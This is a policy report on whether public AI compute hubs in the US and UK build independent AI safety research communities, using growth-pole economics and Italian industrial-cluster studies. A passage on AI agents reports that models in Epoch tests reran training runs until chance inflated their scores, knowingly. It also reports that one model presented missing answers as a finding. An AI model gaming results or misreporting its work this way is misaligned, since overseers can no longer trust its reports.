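# Whether publicly funded compute hubs grow independent AI safety research communities

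## What a public compute hub provides and what would count as a research community

A public compute hub is a publicly funded supercomputer, or pool of credits for renting one, that outside researchers can apply to use for free. The United States, Britain, the European Union, China and India all run or plan public computing schemes for AI, mostly to help their scientists and start-ups keep up. American and British officials also hope that, by widening access to chips, their schemes will help make AI safer. AI safety research is work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and hard to misuse. Alignment research is the part of it that studies whether systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems, so it matters whether free computing time can support a lasting community of researchers outside them.

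### Chips and GPU-hours

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does its task well. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, suit this work because they do many calculations in parallel. The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so their builders link hundreds or thousands of GPUs together.

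The cost of training a language model rises quickly with its size. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), by the NAIRR Task Force, a committee that Congress ordered to plan a national AI computing service, cites estimates of about $50,000 to train a model with 110 million parameters and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. These estimates are old, but university budgets still fall short of the cost of a large training run.

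Safety researchers often download a model with publicly available parameters, look at what happens inside it, retrain it a little and test it thousands of times. This takes far fewer chips than training a model from scratch, but still more than many departments can buy. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $5.3 million to enlarge one machine. The expansion added 34 servers with four Nvidia H100 chips each (Bruch, 2024, *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities*). That is 136 chips at about $39,000 of grant money per chip.

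Compute grants are measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Britain's entry-level grant, the Gateway route, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Three months is about 2,190 hours, so the grant equals about 4.6 chips running without pause, or 100 chips running for just over four days. The larger Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, or roughly 11 to 34 chips running continuously. Isambard-AI, the biggest British machine, has 5,448 chips and could in principle deliver nearly 12 million GPU-hours in three months. A full Gateway grant is less than a thousandth of that.

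Small grants may suit most applicants. Davies and Vipra (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Mapping global approaches to public compute* and concluded that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work, and may also need better support, software and training.

### Three ways of giving access

The most visible form of hub is a machine that the state pays for and a university or national laboratory runs, such as those in the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR). AIRR's first stage, a £250 million programme, paid for Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, and the government has promised to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, while Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips. This matters to users because much AI software depends on Nvidia's own programming tools and needs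 reworking to run on other chips.

A government can also give researchers cloud credits, which are vouchers to spend with a commercial provider. Some Chinese cities use vouchers to cover 40 to 50 per cent of a start-up's computing costs, and India also has a voucher scheme. The state doesn't have to build anything, but it has nothing left once the credits are spent.

In the third arrangement, companies donate the capacity. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources from Microsoft and Nvidia (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). Nagar and Eaves put the total at roughly 5,000 H100 chips' worth of computing power, which they think is probably too little for the whole country's researchers. Donated chips do not come with all the staff that users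 need. When Nvidia's cloud platform joined the pilot, NSF made a separate grant to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to pay for people to set up and tune the system for research groups (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*).

Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, sort public schemes into four families: general-purpose public machines, public machines built for AI, networks of smaller sites, and vouchers. They list AI safety research among the uses that AI-focused public machines serve well, but do not list it under vouchers. This judgement is based on interviews and desk research, and nobody has yet tested which family suits safety work best. They warn of value capture, where the public pays and private companies collect most of the benefit. For example, part of the NAIRR budget buys Nvidia chips, and a student who learns on them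 may well end up working for one of the donors.

### The official case for hubs

The idea of a national AI computing service in the United States came from universities. According to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy were among the first to call for one, in 2019, when they directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Congress responded by creating the NAIRR Task Force, which reported in January 2023.

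The NAIRR Task Force argued that computing power and data had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories. This, it said, was drawing leading academics into a handful of firms and narrowing the range of people and ideas in the field. The Task Force expected wider access to bring in more people, with ideas "that would not otherwise materialize", and to benefit areas including auditing, testing and evaluation, and AI safety.

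Each step is plausible, but the argument depends most on the claim that access will bring in people, and the Task Force itself seems to have been unsure of that. It suggested that federal agencies could start separately funded programmes to bring new researchers into AI, who might then use the chips. Its own budget of $2.6 billion over six years included $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources, while the central line for training and user support was $15 million a year, about 3.5 per cent of the total.

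NSF has so far funded an even leaner version. The Task Force wanted about $60 million a year for an organisation to run the service day to day. In September 2026 NSF set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service, with $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which leads it. That is $7 million a year, for what looks like a shorter list of duties. NSF has also begun a $100 million programme of regional hubs, initially ten, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. That programme is partly meant to fund workforce training, so it may provide some of the missing support.

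British officials stress economic growth more, but safety is also one of their goals. The government asked the consultants it hired to evaluate AIRR to find out whether it had led to more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI and "safer AI", according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, a copy of the contract notice.

The claim that public compute hubs grow independent safety research communities combines several things these officials said, though none of them explicitly promised such a community. They said that safety is one of the fields to benefit and that too much research capacity sits inside companies. In its call for bids to run the operations centre, NSF said the centre's outreach would "help grow a national AI research community". The underlying expectation is close to what regional economists call a growth pole, a large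 investment meant to attract skills and further activity until growth sustains itself.

### Who counts as independent

In this report, "independent" AI safety researchers include people who work at institutions, not only the freelancers the term often describes in everyday use. If it covered only freelancers with no institution, hubs would have almost nobody to help. For example, the NAIRR Task Force's draft law limited access to people affiliated with a university, a non-profit, a government body or a small company with federal funding, so a researcher working alone from savings would not have qualified.

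In this report, an independent researcher is someone who is not employed by a frontier AI company and whose research agenda and publications no such company controls. Frontier AI companies are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models. We note dependence on a government separately, because governments and companies put different kinds of pressure on researchers.

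A university group that lives partly on company grants is independent if the company cannot choose its questions or block its papers, though it is exposed if the money stops. University affiliation alone is weak evidence of independence, because a group's contract may still give the company a veto over publication. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how scientists use ChatGPT, lists Berkeley and Duke among its affiliations, but the two authors with university posts also work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. The paper discloses this on its first page, but someone counting university papers from a database could easily miss it. Donated compute raises a milder version of the problem. OpenAI is one of NAIRR's partners, and a researcher who uses a company's credits to look for faults in that company's models has a reason to soften criticism even when no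 contract requires it.

A non-profit working on a government machine easily meets the test of independence from companies, but it is exposed to decisions by the state. Beginning in April 2025, NSF cancelled many research grants after the Trump administration's cost-cutting office judged them too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled work was on detecting deepfakes, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Deepfake detection is close to safety research by most definitions. A group whose only chips also came from NSF would have had few other resources to continue its work. Eligibility rules also affect what a non-profit can study. Under the UK government's rules for the Gateway route, only research organisations may do fundamental research, and every project must aim to benefit the UK.

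The hardest case to classify is a government safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models for the state. No company employs them, so this report counts them as independent of industry but notes that they depend on government. Such an institute may need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and if the developer could then suppress the findings, that piece of work would not meet the definition. The government also creates these jobs by paying the salaries. If an institute hires 50 people and gives them time on a national supercomputer, the field has grown, but the growth is better attributed to the salaries than to the supercomputer.

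### Five rungs of evidence

Defenders and critics of hubs tend to cite numbers that measure different things. It helps to order these measures from easiest to hardest to count.

| Rung | What an evaluator counts | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hours granted | GPU-hours awarded to safety projects | Computing time the same people could have found elsewhere |
| 2. Hours used | GPU-hours in which those projects ran work | Work they would have run on rented or university chips |
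| 3. Work published | Safety papers, tools and datasets | Output of similar applicants who got no grant |
| 4. People who stay | Researchers still in independent safety work years later | Careers of similar people who never had a grant |
| 5. A community that outlasts the subsidy | Groups that still recruit, publish and raise money after the free hours end | Growth of the field where there was no hub |

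An allocation permits a project to use a set number of GPU-hours, but the project may not use them all. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours and three months to use them can spend half that time getting its code to run, then lose whatever hours remain at the deadline. Heavy use does not guarantee safety findings, since experiments can fail and some runs may have nothing to do with safety.

The distinction between publishing and staying matters most for independence. A doctoral student can write a good safety paper on a public machine and join a frontier company the next month. The move may improve the company's safety work, but the independent community loses a member. The example measures proposed by the NAIRR Task Force would not capture this loss. They include the number of users who go on to work in universities, non-profits or the private sector, and what those users earn, so a well-paid job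 at OpenAI would count as a success. For its goal of trustworthy AI, the Task Force suggested counting things like tools, papers and visits to ethics training, but none of its examples counts the people who work on safety.

A research community, for the purposes of this claim, has members who check each other's results and train newcomers, and enough sources of funding and jobs to survive losing any one of them. Researchers who stay do not necessarily form one, since twenty people on separate grants may never read one another's work. Some safety research is theory and needs few chips, so a community could also exist with very little computing. Finding one near a hub therefore does not prove that the hub produced it.

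This is why every rung needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Other British schemes show how much difference it makes. The *ISCF Next Generation Services Evaluation* (2023), from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, followed up businesses that had applied unsuccessfully to a programme for services built on AI and data. Half of them did not drop their projects, so crediting such a programme with every project it funds would overstate its effect, perhaps by a lot. A later UKRI review of the wider fund (2026) used technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic idea to working product. Funded projects climbed about 2.4 steps. In the four parts of the fund with comparable data, rejected applicants climbed 1.5 steps fewer, which suggests they still made some progress without the money. Even this comparison probably overstates the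 fund's effect, because reviewers try to pick the projects most likely to succeed.

Displacement, where activity only moves from somewhere else, can also be mistaken for growth. If a safety researcher leaves one university for another with a better computer, the second university's count goes up but the field stays the same size.

The NAIRR Task Force called for independent evaluation against "counterfactuals" and set aside $30 million for it over six years, just over 1 per cent of the budget. The evidence offered so far is weaker than that. NSF wrote in 2026 that the pilot had enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue", but gave no measurement of how much of it would have gone ahead anyway. Britain paid £265,224 to evaluate its £250 million programme, about a tenth of one per cent. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*,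 reports that around two-fifths of AIRR's users told the evaluators that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users are well placed to say what they did with the machine but not what they would have done without it, and they have an obvious interest in its staying free.

Timing also limits the evidence. The Task Force expected evaluators to begin measuring a programme's outcomes in its fourth to sixth years and its broader impacts in its seventh to ninth. Counting from the pilot's launch, the fourth year is 2027. Evidence for the top rung will take longer still, because it can be observed only after a subsidy stops. NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, and AIRR is growing, so neither programme's researchers have yet had to work without the subsidy.

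## Why hardware might or might not attract researchers

Regional economists have argued for seventy years over whether a government can start growth in a place by building one very large project there. The case for compute hubs resembles the growth-pole idea, which goes back to the French economist François Perroux. He wrote in 1955 that growth "appears at growth points or poles with varying intensities" and spreads outward from them. Perroux was describing how economies grow, but planners in France, Italy and Brazil took his description as advice, as Caloffi and Serra recount in *Revisiting Perroux’s development poles* (2022). They reasoned that if growth begins at poles, a state can put a pole in a poor region and growth will spread from it.

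### How a large plant is meant to start a local economy

The economist Albert Hirschman described the mechanism in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), where he called the ties between industries linkages. A backward linkage connects a plant to its suppliers, and a forward linkage connects it to the firms that use its products.

A new steelworks in a farming region needs cranes repaired, meals cooked and scrap delivered, which gives local firms a reason to start offering these services. It also has to train a few thousand welders, electricians and furnace operators, some of whom later leave for other employers or open their own workshops. A pipe maker might then build a factory in the town because it has both steel and skilled workers, and that factory would need suppliers too. If this repeats enough times, the town will have many employers, and the steelworks could close without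 ruining the others.

Hirschman accepted that a steelworks in a poor region would be far too big for its surroundings. He thought poor regions had more trouble finding good investment opportunities than finding money, and that a lopsided investment would create those opportunities. If the steelworks' managers can't find a repair shop within fifty miles, anyone with some capital can see that opening one would make money.

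A large plant builds a local economy only if its purchases, products and skills reach the people nearby, and often they don't. According to Caloffi and Serra, the state steelworks at Taranto in southern Italy got its raw materials mainly through its parent company, did most of the processing in-house and sold to customers elsewhere. Schachter and Bevilaqua write in *Assessment of Long Run Impact of a Growth Pole in Melfi, Basilicata* that most of the capital goods for Fiat's car plant at Melfi came from outside the area. A plant like this can employ thousands of people and still give local firms little to supply or build on. Italians call the result a cathedral in the desert, a large state-backed plant around which no local economy forms. Politicians who mainly want an impressive project to open have little reason to check beforehand whether local firms will benefit.

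### The same links at a compute hub

A hub's purchases from suppliers do little for AI safety research. Its operators spend heavily on chips and electricity, and a sale such as Bristol's supercomputer does not lead a chip designer like Nvidia to hire safety researchers. Any growth has to come from the people the machine attracts once it is running: users, engineers, supervisors and later employers.

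Free access to chips attracts anyone with heavy calculations to do, including climate modellers and drug designers. For safety research to grow, some people who would have worked on something else have to choose it. A doctoral student in machine learning might pick interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because the hub lets her run experiments she couldn't otherwise afford. She is more likely to do so if somebody in her department already works on it.

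The engineers who run the hub's machine and help users adapt their code learn skills that are useful to every research group they later join, so these trained engineers are probably the hub's most valuable by-product. Their skills are also useful to every AI company, and the companies usually pay better than research groups.

Supervisors choose the problems, notice badly designed experiments and train the students. They are harder to produce because it takes many years to become one, so in the short run a hub can only attract them from elsewhere. The NAIRR Task Force argued that scarce computing drove leading academics into companies. Public chips could therefore bring some of them back, if chips were the main reason they left. But salaries, colleagues and early access to new models also draw people to companies, and a public machine changes none of these.

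The comparison with steel looks worst for hubs when it comes to later employers. A pipe factory opens near a steelworks because people pay for pipes. Most safety research has no such customer, since its benefits go largely to people who never pay for it. Universities, non-profits and government institutes can employ safety researchers, but only with money from grants, donations or public budgets, which free GPU-hours don't provide. A few firms may sell testing and auditing. If these employers don't grow alongside the hub, many of the people who learned on it will go to frontier companies or leave the field.

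A compute hub suits Perroux's theory better than a factory does in one respect. His poles existed in an abstract space of economic ties, and Caloffi and Serra explain that it was mainly his followers who applied them to geographic places. A hub's users can log in from any town, so it can serve a scattered field without first turning Bristol or San Diego into a centre of safety research. But because users have no need to meet, the hub's managers probably have to organise the kind of contact that lets furnace workers at a steelworks learn from one another on every shift. They could do this with workshops, shared code and visiting posts.

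### What a group must already know

A group with a good question and a free machine may still get little out of the machine. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why some companies gain more than others from knowledge that is open to all of them. They defined absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company's staff already know. In their account, spending on research therefore both produces inventions and teaches the staff enough to understand other people's inventions.

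Cohen and Levinthal concluded that what a company learns this year limits what it can learn next year. A company that fails to invest early may therefore never catch up, partly because its staff cannot tell what they are missing. Hiring one expert doesn't fully solve the problem, because colleagues have to know enough to work with that person.

The argument extends from companies to research groups, and from knowledge to equipment. Capable doctoral students whose supervisor has only trained models that fit on a single chip may not recognise which safety questions they could answer with a hundred chips, so they apply for time to run a bigger version of their current project, or don't apply. If they win time, they have to split a model across many servers and save its state regularly so that one broken chip does not end the run. On Dawn, which uses Intel chips, they may also have to rework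 their software. Manuals cover a lot of this, but researchers usually learn to guess which fault to check first by working beside someone who has seen such faults before.

Suppose the model's error jumps on the second day of the run. An experienced person may know whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved version or look for corrupted data, while the students have to guess. A hundred chips use up a full British Gateway grant in just over four days, so one wrong guess could waste most of it.

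If Cohen and Levinthal are right, groups that already know how to train large models will apply more often and get more from each GPU-hour, so a hub could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Their argument also provides the best defence of hubs for beginners. People build absorptive capacity by doing research, so a group that wastes its first grant may use a second one well. Beginners would therefore need a second grant, and preferably an engineer to work with the students for a few weeks. A series of unconnected three-month allocations is probably a poor way to teach them.

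None of this matters much for the many safety projects that need only a small downloaded model, a few chips and ordinary machine-learning skills.

### Compute and people in one formula

Economists have a standard formula for what happens when one input grows much faster than another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), with s = 1/(1 − r)

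Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is the number of researchers and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a group that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by s per cent. When s is close to zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). Economists call the inputs complements when s is below 1, because each then raises the value of the other so much that adding only one brings quickly shrinking gains.

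If a is 0.3 and we start with one unit of compute and one of researchers, output is also 1. A value of 0.3 fits research in general, where labour makes up about 70 per cent of research and development spending, according to NSF figures cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). With s = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.3/K + 0.7/L). Ten times the compute then raises output to 1/(0.03 + 0.7), or 1.37, while twice the researchers raises it to 1/(0.3 + 0.35), or 1.54.

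| Change | Output if s = 0.5 | Output if s = 1 | Output if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Twice the researchers | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| Both | 2.63 | 3.24 | 3.76 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured s for independent safety research, although the economist Fabian Waldinger has compared German universities that lost scientists with those that lost buildings.

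If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (s) is 0.5, no amount of extra compute can raise the group's output above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times its initial level. Doubling the staff would raise output more and cost less. If the group initially spends 30 per cent of its budget on compute and 70 per cent on people, doubling the staff costs an extra 0.7 times that budget, while a tenfold increase in compute costs an extra 2.7 times.

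However, this result depends heavily on the value of a. At the starting point, a = 0.3 means that 1 per cent more compute raises output by 0.3 per cent. A university group whose students queue for one shared server would surely gain more than that. With a = 0.5 and s still at 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies output by 1.82, while twice the researchers multiplies it by 1.33. Ten times the compute is the better option whenever a is above about 0.36. So even if compute and people are strong complements, a hub can do a lot for groups that have people and no chips.

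The bottom row of the table is a version of Hirschman's argument. When s = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 54 per cent before the chips arrive and by 92 per cent afterwards, so a lopsided investment in hardware makes hiring much more worthwhile. In Hirschman's town, somebody opens the repair shop because they keep the profit. A university loses no revenue if it fails to hire a safety supervisor, and other departments will use the spare GPU-hours, so nobody in particular has a reason to fix the shortage, even though it is just as real.

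Only one study comes close to estimating s for AI research, and it concerns companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave s = 2.58, meaning compute replaces people easily. With that value, the formula above gives about 2.9 for ten times the compute.

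Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different measure of compute: the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This time s was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If s is zero, running ten times as many of these experiments adds nothing without more people. The two estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell over the decade, while the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both estimates, with good reason. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

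Which of the two measures suits a safety researcher depends on the question they study. Someone who looks for deceptive behaviour in small open models can judge a hub by its number of chips, but someone who needs models close to the best available has to count the near-frontier experiments it can run. That number may not grow even if the hub does. If Britain expands its public capacity twentyfold by 2030 and the compute behind the largest models also grows twentyfold, British researchers will be able to run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before.

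### Could AI agents take the researchers' place?

So far L has meant people, but by late 2026 that is hard to defend. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out long tasks on a computer, can now write the code for an experiment, run it and chart the results, which are jobs that supervisors give to junior researchers. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, described the model as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". If a hub's chips can run such agents, then compute also supplies labour, and a hub without many people may not be a cathedral in the desert.

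Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model by defining L as human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the available compute can run. Suppose a group receives ten units of compute, uses five for experiments and spends the other five on agents that do the full work of one researcher. With s = 0.5 and a = 0.3, output is 2.4, compared with 1.37 if all ten units go to experiments. Output is higher because the agents add the equivalent of another researcher, even though compute is no better at replacing people within an experiment.

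*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides experimental evidence that better agents save researchers time. In this pilot, METR, a non-profit evaluation group, gave people eight hours to speed up a script for retraining a model. It randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This was a single, well-defined engineering task with a person in charge throughout, so it is stronger evidence that agents make researchers more productive than that agents can replace them. The result is still encouraging for groups that lack engineering experience, since an agent may find the fault that would have stopped the five students in their first week.

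Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has come close to directly testing what compute can achieve without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe giving Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, under a third of a full Gateway grant, and asking them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They measured success against a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after the testers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

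Both models also overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and the records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the figures. The human method was probably in the training data of newer models, but they still failed to match it. For a hub, the false reports may be a worse problem than the low scores, because a group without an experienced supervisor could easily have believed them.

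Epoch's November 2026 tests, which used newer models on its own everyday work, support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. In the same tests, models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

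These weaknesses are in the supervisor's part of the job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if agents lack "taste", a shortage of human labour can hold research back and reduce the value of extra compute for running agents. Epoch's results fit that description. They suggest that agents can already do some of a junior researcher's work but still need someone senior to check it, which makes supervisors scarcer relative to other inputs.

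That could change within a year or two. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and Epoch now uses a model to make some of its basic charts because the results are usually acceptable on the first attempt. Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly didn't choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite a claim from a broader analysis that AI's taste in experiments already exceeds an expert baseline. Agents do best on clearly defined tasks, so the first safety projects to need fewer people will probably be those that can be scored automatically, such as finding inputs that make a model break its rules.

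Agents also make it harder for safety groups to be independent. The leading AI companies keep the parameters of their best models private, so a public compute hub can run only models whose parameters anyone may download. On cybersecurity tasks, the best of these perform about as well as the top private models from six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A safety group that wants the strongest available agent has to rent it from a company it may be studying, which can raise the price or withdraw access.

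AI agents good enough to replace junior researchers would increase the number of safety papers per GPU-hour, perhaps by a lot, but not necessarily the number of safety researchers. Students become supervisors largely by running experiments, making mistakes and having someone explain what went wrong. If a supervisor with a large compute allocation can give that work to agents instead, a hub may produce more research while training fewer future researchers.

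## Long-run studies of state-built industrial clusters

In theory, a large state investment can either start a local economy or leave an isolated facility that brings little other business to the area. Governments made many such investments in the twentieth century, and economists can now follow some of the places they chose for forty years or more. None of these programmes involved AI research, but they are useful evidence because their records continue long after the subsidies ended. No compute programme is old enough yet to have comparable records.

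Fair comparisons are hard to find because governments don't choose sites at random. Promising towns might have grown anyway, and a programme that helped the poorest towns can look like a failure. The best studies therefore look for places that got or missed a factory for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects, such as a boundary rule, the range of a bomber or a fire.

### Italy's Industrial Development Areas

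Around 1950 southern Italy produced about half as much per person as the rest of the country, and the government set up an agency, the Cassa per il Mezzogiorno, to develop the south. The agency began with infrastructure and farmland, and around 1960 it started paying companies to build and enlarge factories. It offered the best terms in 14 Industrial Development Areas, each made up of a provincial capital and surrounding municipalities. Almost all the grants went to manufacturers. The areas lost their special terms in the late 1970s, and the whole southern programme ended in 1992.

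*Place-Based Industrial Policies and Local Development in the Long Run* (Incoronato and Lattanzio, 2026) uses censuses from 1911 to 2011 to count the workers in each municipality. The government had chosen areas with potential, so comparing them directly with the rest of the South would be misleading. In 1951, before the areas existed, their municipalities had 49 workers per square kilometre, compared with 10 in other southern municipalities.

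They got around this by using a contiguity rule. With a few exceptions, every municipality that bordered the provincial capital had to join the area, while those farther out might or might not. The rule took no account of a municipality's prospects, and it makes the chance of belonging to an area fall suddenly at the outer edge of each capital's immediate neighbours.

Economists call a comparison across such a line a regression discontinuity. Job density normally falls gradually with distance from a city. If it drops abruptly at the line, and nothing else changes there, membership of the area is the likely cause. Incoronato and Lattanzio found no such drop in 1911, 1927 or 1951, but one appeared in the 1970s and then grew.

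By 1991, municipalities just inside the line had about 43 more workers per square kilometre than those just outside. By 2011 the difference was 63, as large as the sample's average job density. The effect of membership must be larger, because many municipalities outside the line had also joined. Being inside raised the chance of membership by 39 percentage points, so dividing 43 by 0.39 gives an effect of about 111 workers per square kilometre in 1991. The same calculation gives 161 for 2011.

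These estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error on the 2011 difference that runs from roughly 10 to 116 workers. A second method, which left out the capitals and followed their neighbours over time, put the gain at about 25 workers by the end of the programme and nearly 50 by 2011. Both methods show the gain growing for decades after the special terms ended, which is rare in studies of this kind.

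Most of the later growth came from businesses that the programme had not subsidised. Factory jobs increased while the grants lasted, then levelled off and slowly declined. Shops, hotels and restaurants grew alongside the factories, presumably because factory workers spent their wages there. In the 1980s, skilled services such as computing, finance and consulting began to grow too, and by 2011 they accounted for almost half of the extra service jobs.

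Incoronato and Lattanzio think the type of factory explains this. The areas had attracted more high-technology manufacturing, which buys about twice as much in skilled services as low-technology manufacturing does. It also left behind skilled workers whom service firms could hire, though the evidence for this second effect is thinner. Most people whom skilled service firms hired after 1990 did not come from another job, and many came straight from higher education. The factories may have mattered mainly by giving educated young people a reason to settle there. Inclusion in an area raised the share of residents in their early thirties who had a university degree in 2011 by about 9 percentage points.

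The Italian case is encouraging for hubs in one way, because a subsidy for one activity can lead to another that needs more skill and no subsidy. But the Italian consultants and programmers had paying customers, and most safety researchers do not. If a compute hub followed the same pattern, it would more likely attract AI start-ups than safety groups. These would also be slow to appear, since skilled services in Italy started growing about twenty years after the first factory grants.

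Some of the early job gains were jobs lost by neighbouring municipalities. Incoronato and Lattanzio compared municipalities just outside the line with similar ones around cities in central and northern Italy. During the 1970s the southern municipalities lost about 5 workers per square kilometre, equal to a fifth of the gain inside the line. The loss was concentrated in manufacturing, where it equalled 30 to 50 per cent of the apparent gain. It then faded, and by 2011 the neighbours may have benefited slightly. An evaluation in the 1970s would have overstated the growth in factory jobs and missed the later growth in skilled services.

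### The same subsidies in weaker places

Under the southern programme, only companies south of a border across central Italy could get the agency's grants, so Incoronato and Lattanzio also compared municipalities within 50 kilometres on either side. Those just south of the border received about as much money as the municipalities that touched the provincial capitals. Grants to firms came to roughly €4,500 per resident, compared with €5,000 around the capitals, and infrastructure spending was slightly higher.

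The results were much worse. Factory employment rose while the programme lasted and then fell back, and service employment never rose. Wages were higher south of the border in 1991, but not in 2011. Residents did not become better educated, and the share in highly skilled jobs fell a little.

Incoronato and Lattanzio attribute the difference mostly to starting conditions. In 1951 the municipalities near the border had 7 workers per square kilometre, while those around the capitals had 19. The border municipalities were also mountainous, with an average elevation of 728 metres, and far from large cities. But schooling differed little at the start, when about 1.8 per cent of people near the border had finished high school, compared with 2.2 per cent around the capitals. So the comparison is better evidence for the value of a nearby city than of an educated population.

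The evidence is also only suggestive, as Incoronato and Lattanzio acknowledge. Unlike the border municipalities, each Industrial Development Area had a consortium of local authorities that planned its investments. Companies may also have invested in the areas because the government had publicly committed to them. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

Researchers can use a hub from anywhere, so the starting conditions that matter are probably those of the research group. A group that already has an experienced supervisor, an engineer and a few capable students is like the suburb of a provincial capital, while a lone lecturer interested in safety is more like a village near the border. If so, a hub meant to build a lasting community should give most of its compute time to groups that already have people.

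The strongest groups are also the most likely to find chips elsewhere, so free GPU-hours change less for them. The Italian government partly avoided this problem by choosing the most promising places in a poor region. A hub could similarly look for groups with good supervisors and little hardware. Those groups also gained most from extra chips in the earlier calculation that treated compute and researchers as complements.

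### Local gains and national gains

A region can gain a lot from a programme while the country gains little. Cerrato and Filippucci studied the whole southern programme, which cost about $450 billion at 2010 prices, in *How Big Is the Big Push?* (2025). They used a broader list of 48 industrial areas, including many small ones, and compared municipalities in those areas with southern municipalities that had been similar before the programme. By 2011, employment was 28 per cent higher in the industrial areas than in the comparison municipalities.

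When Cerrato and Filippucci repeated the analysis for whole provinces, migration records showed that almost all of the extra employment came from more people moving in from other provinces or fewer leaving. Output per worker did not clearly rise. The migration result is consistent with the finding that displacement around the 14 areas faded, because that comparison covered only municipalities within 16 kilometres of the line and so did not capture workers who would otherwise have moved to cities such as Milan.

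Cerrato and Filippucci then built a model of the Italian economy to estimate what would have happened without the programme. They estimated that the programme raised output in 2011 by 19 per cent in the South and lowered it by 2.7 per cent in the rest of the country, for a national gain of 1.6 per cent. Losses elsewhere cancelled about half of the South's gains. The benefits still exceeded the costs by about a third, but spreading the same money evenly over the whole population would have done more good. These national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on the model's assumptions, such as how readily people move.

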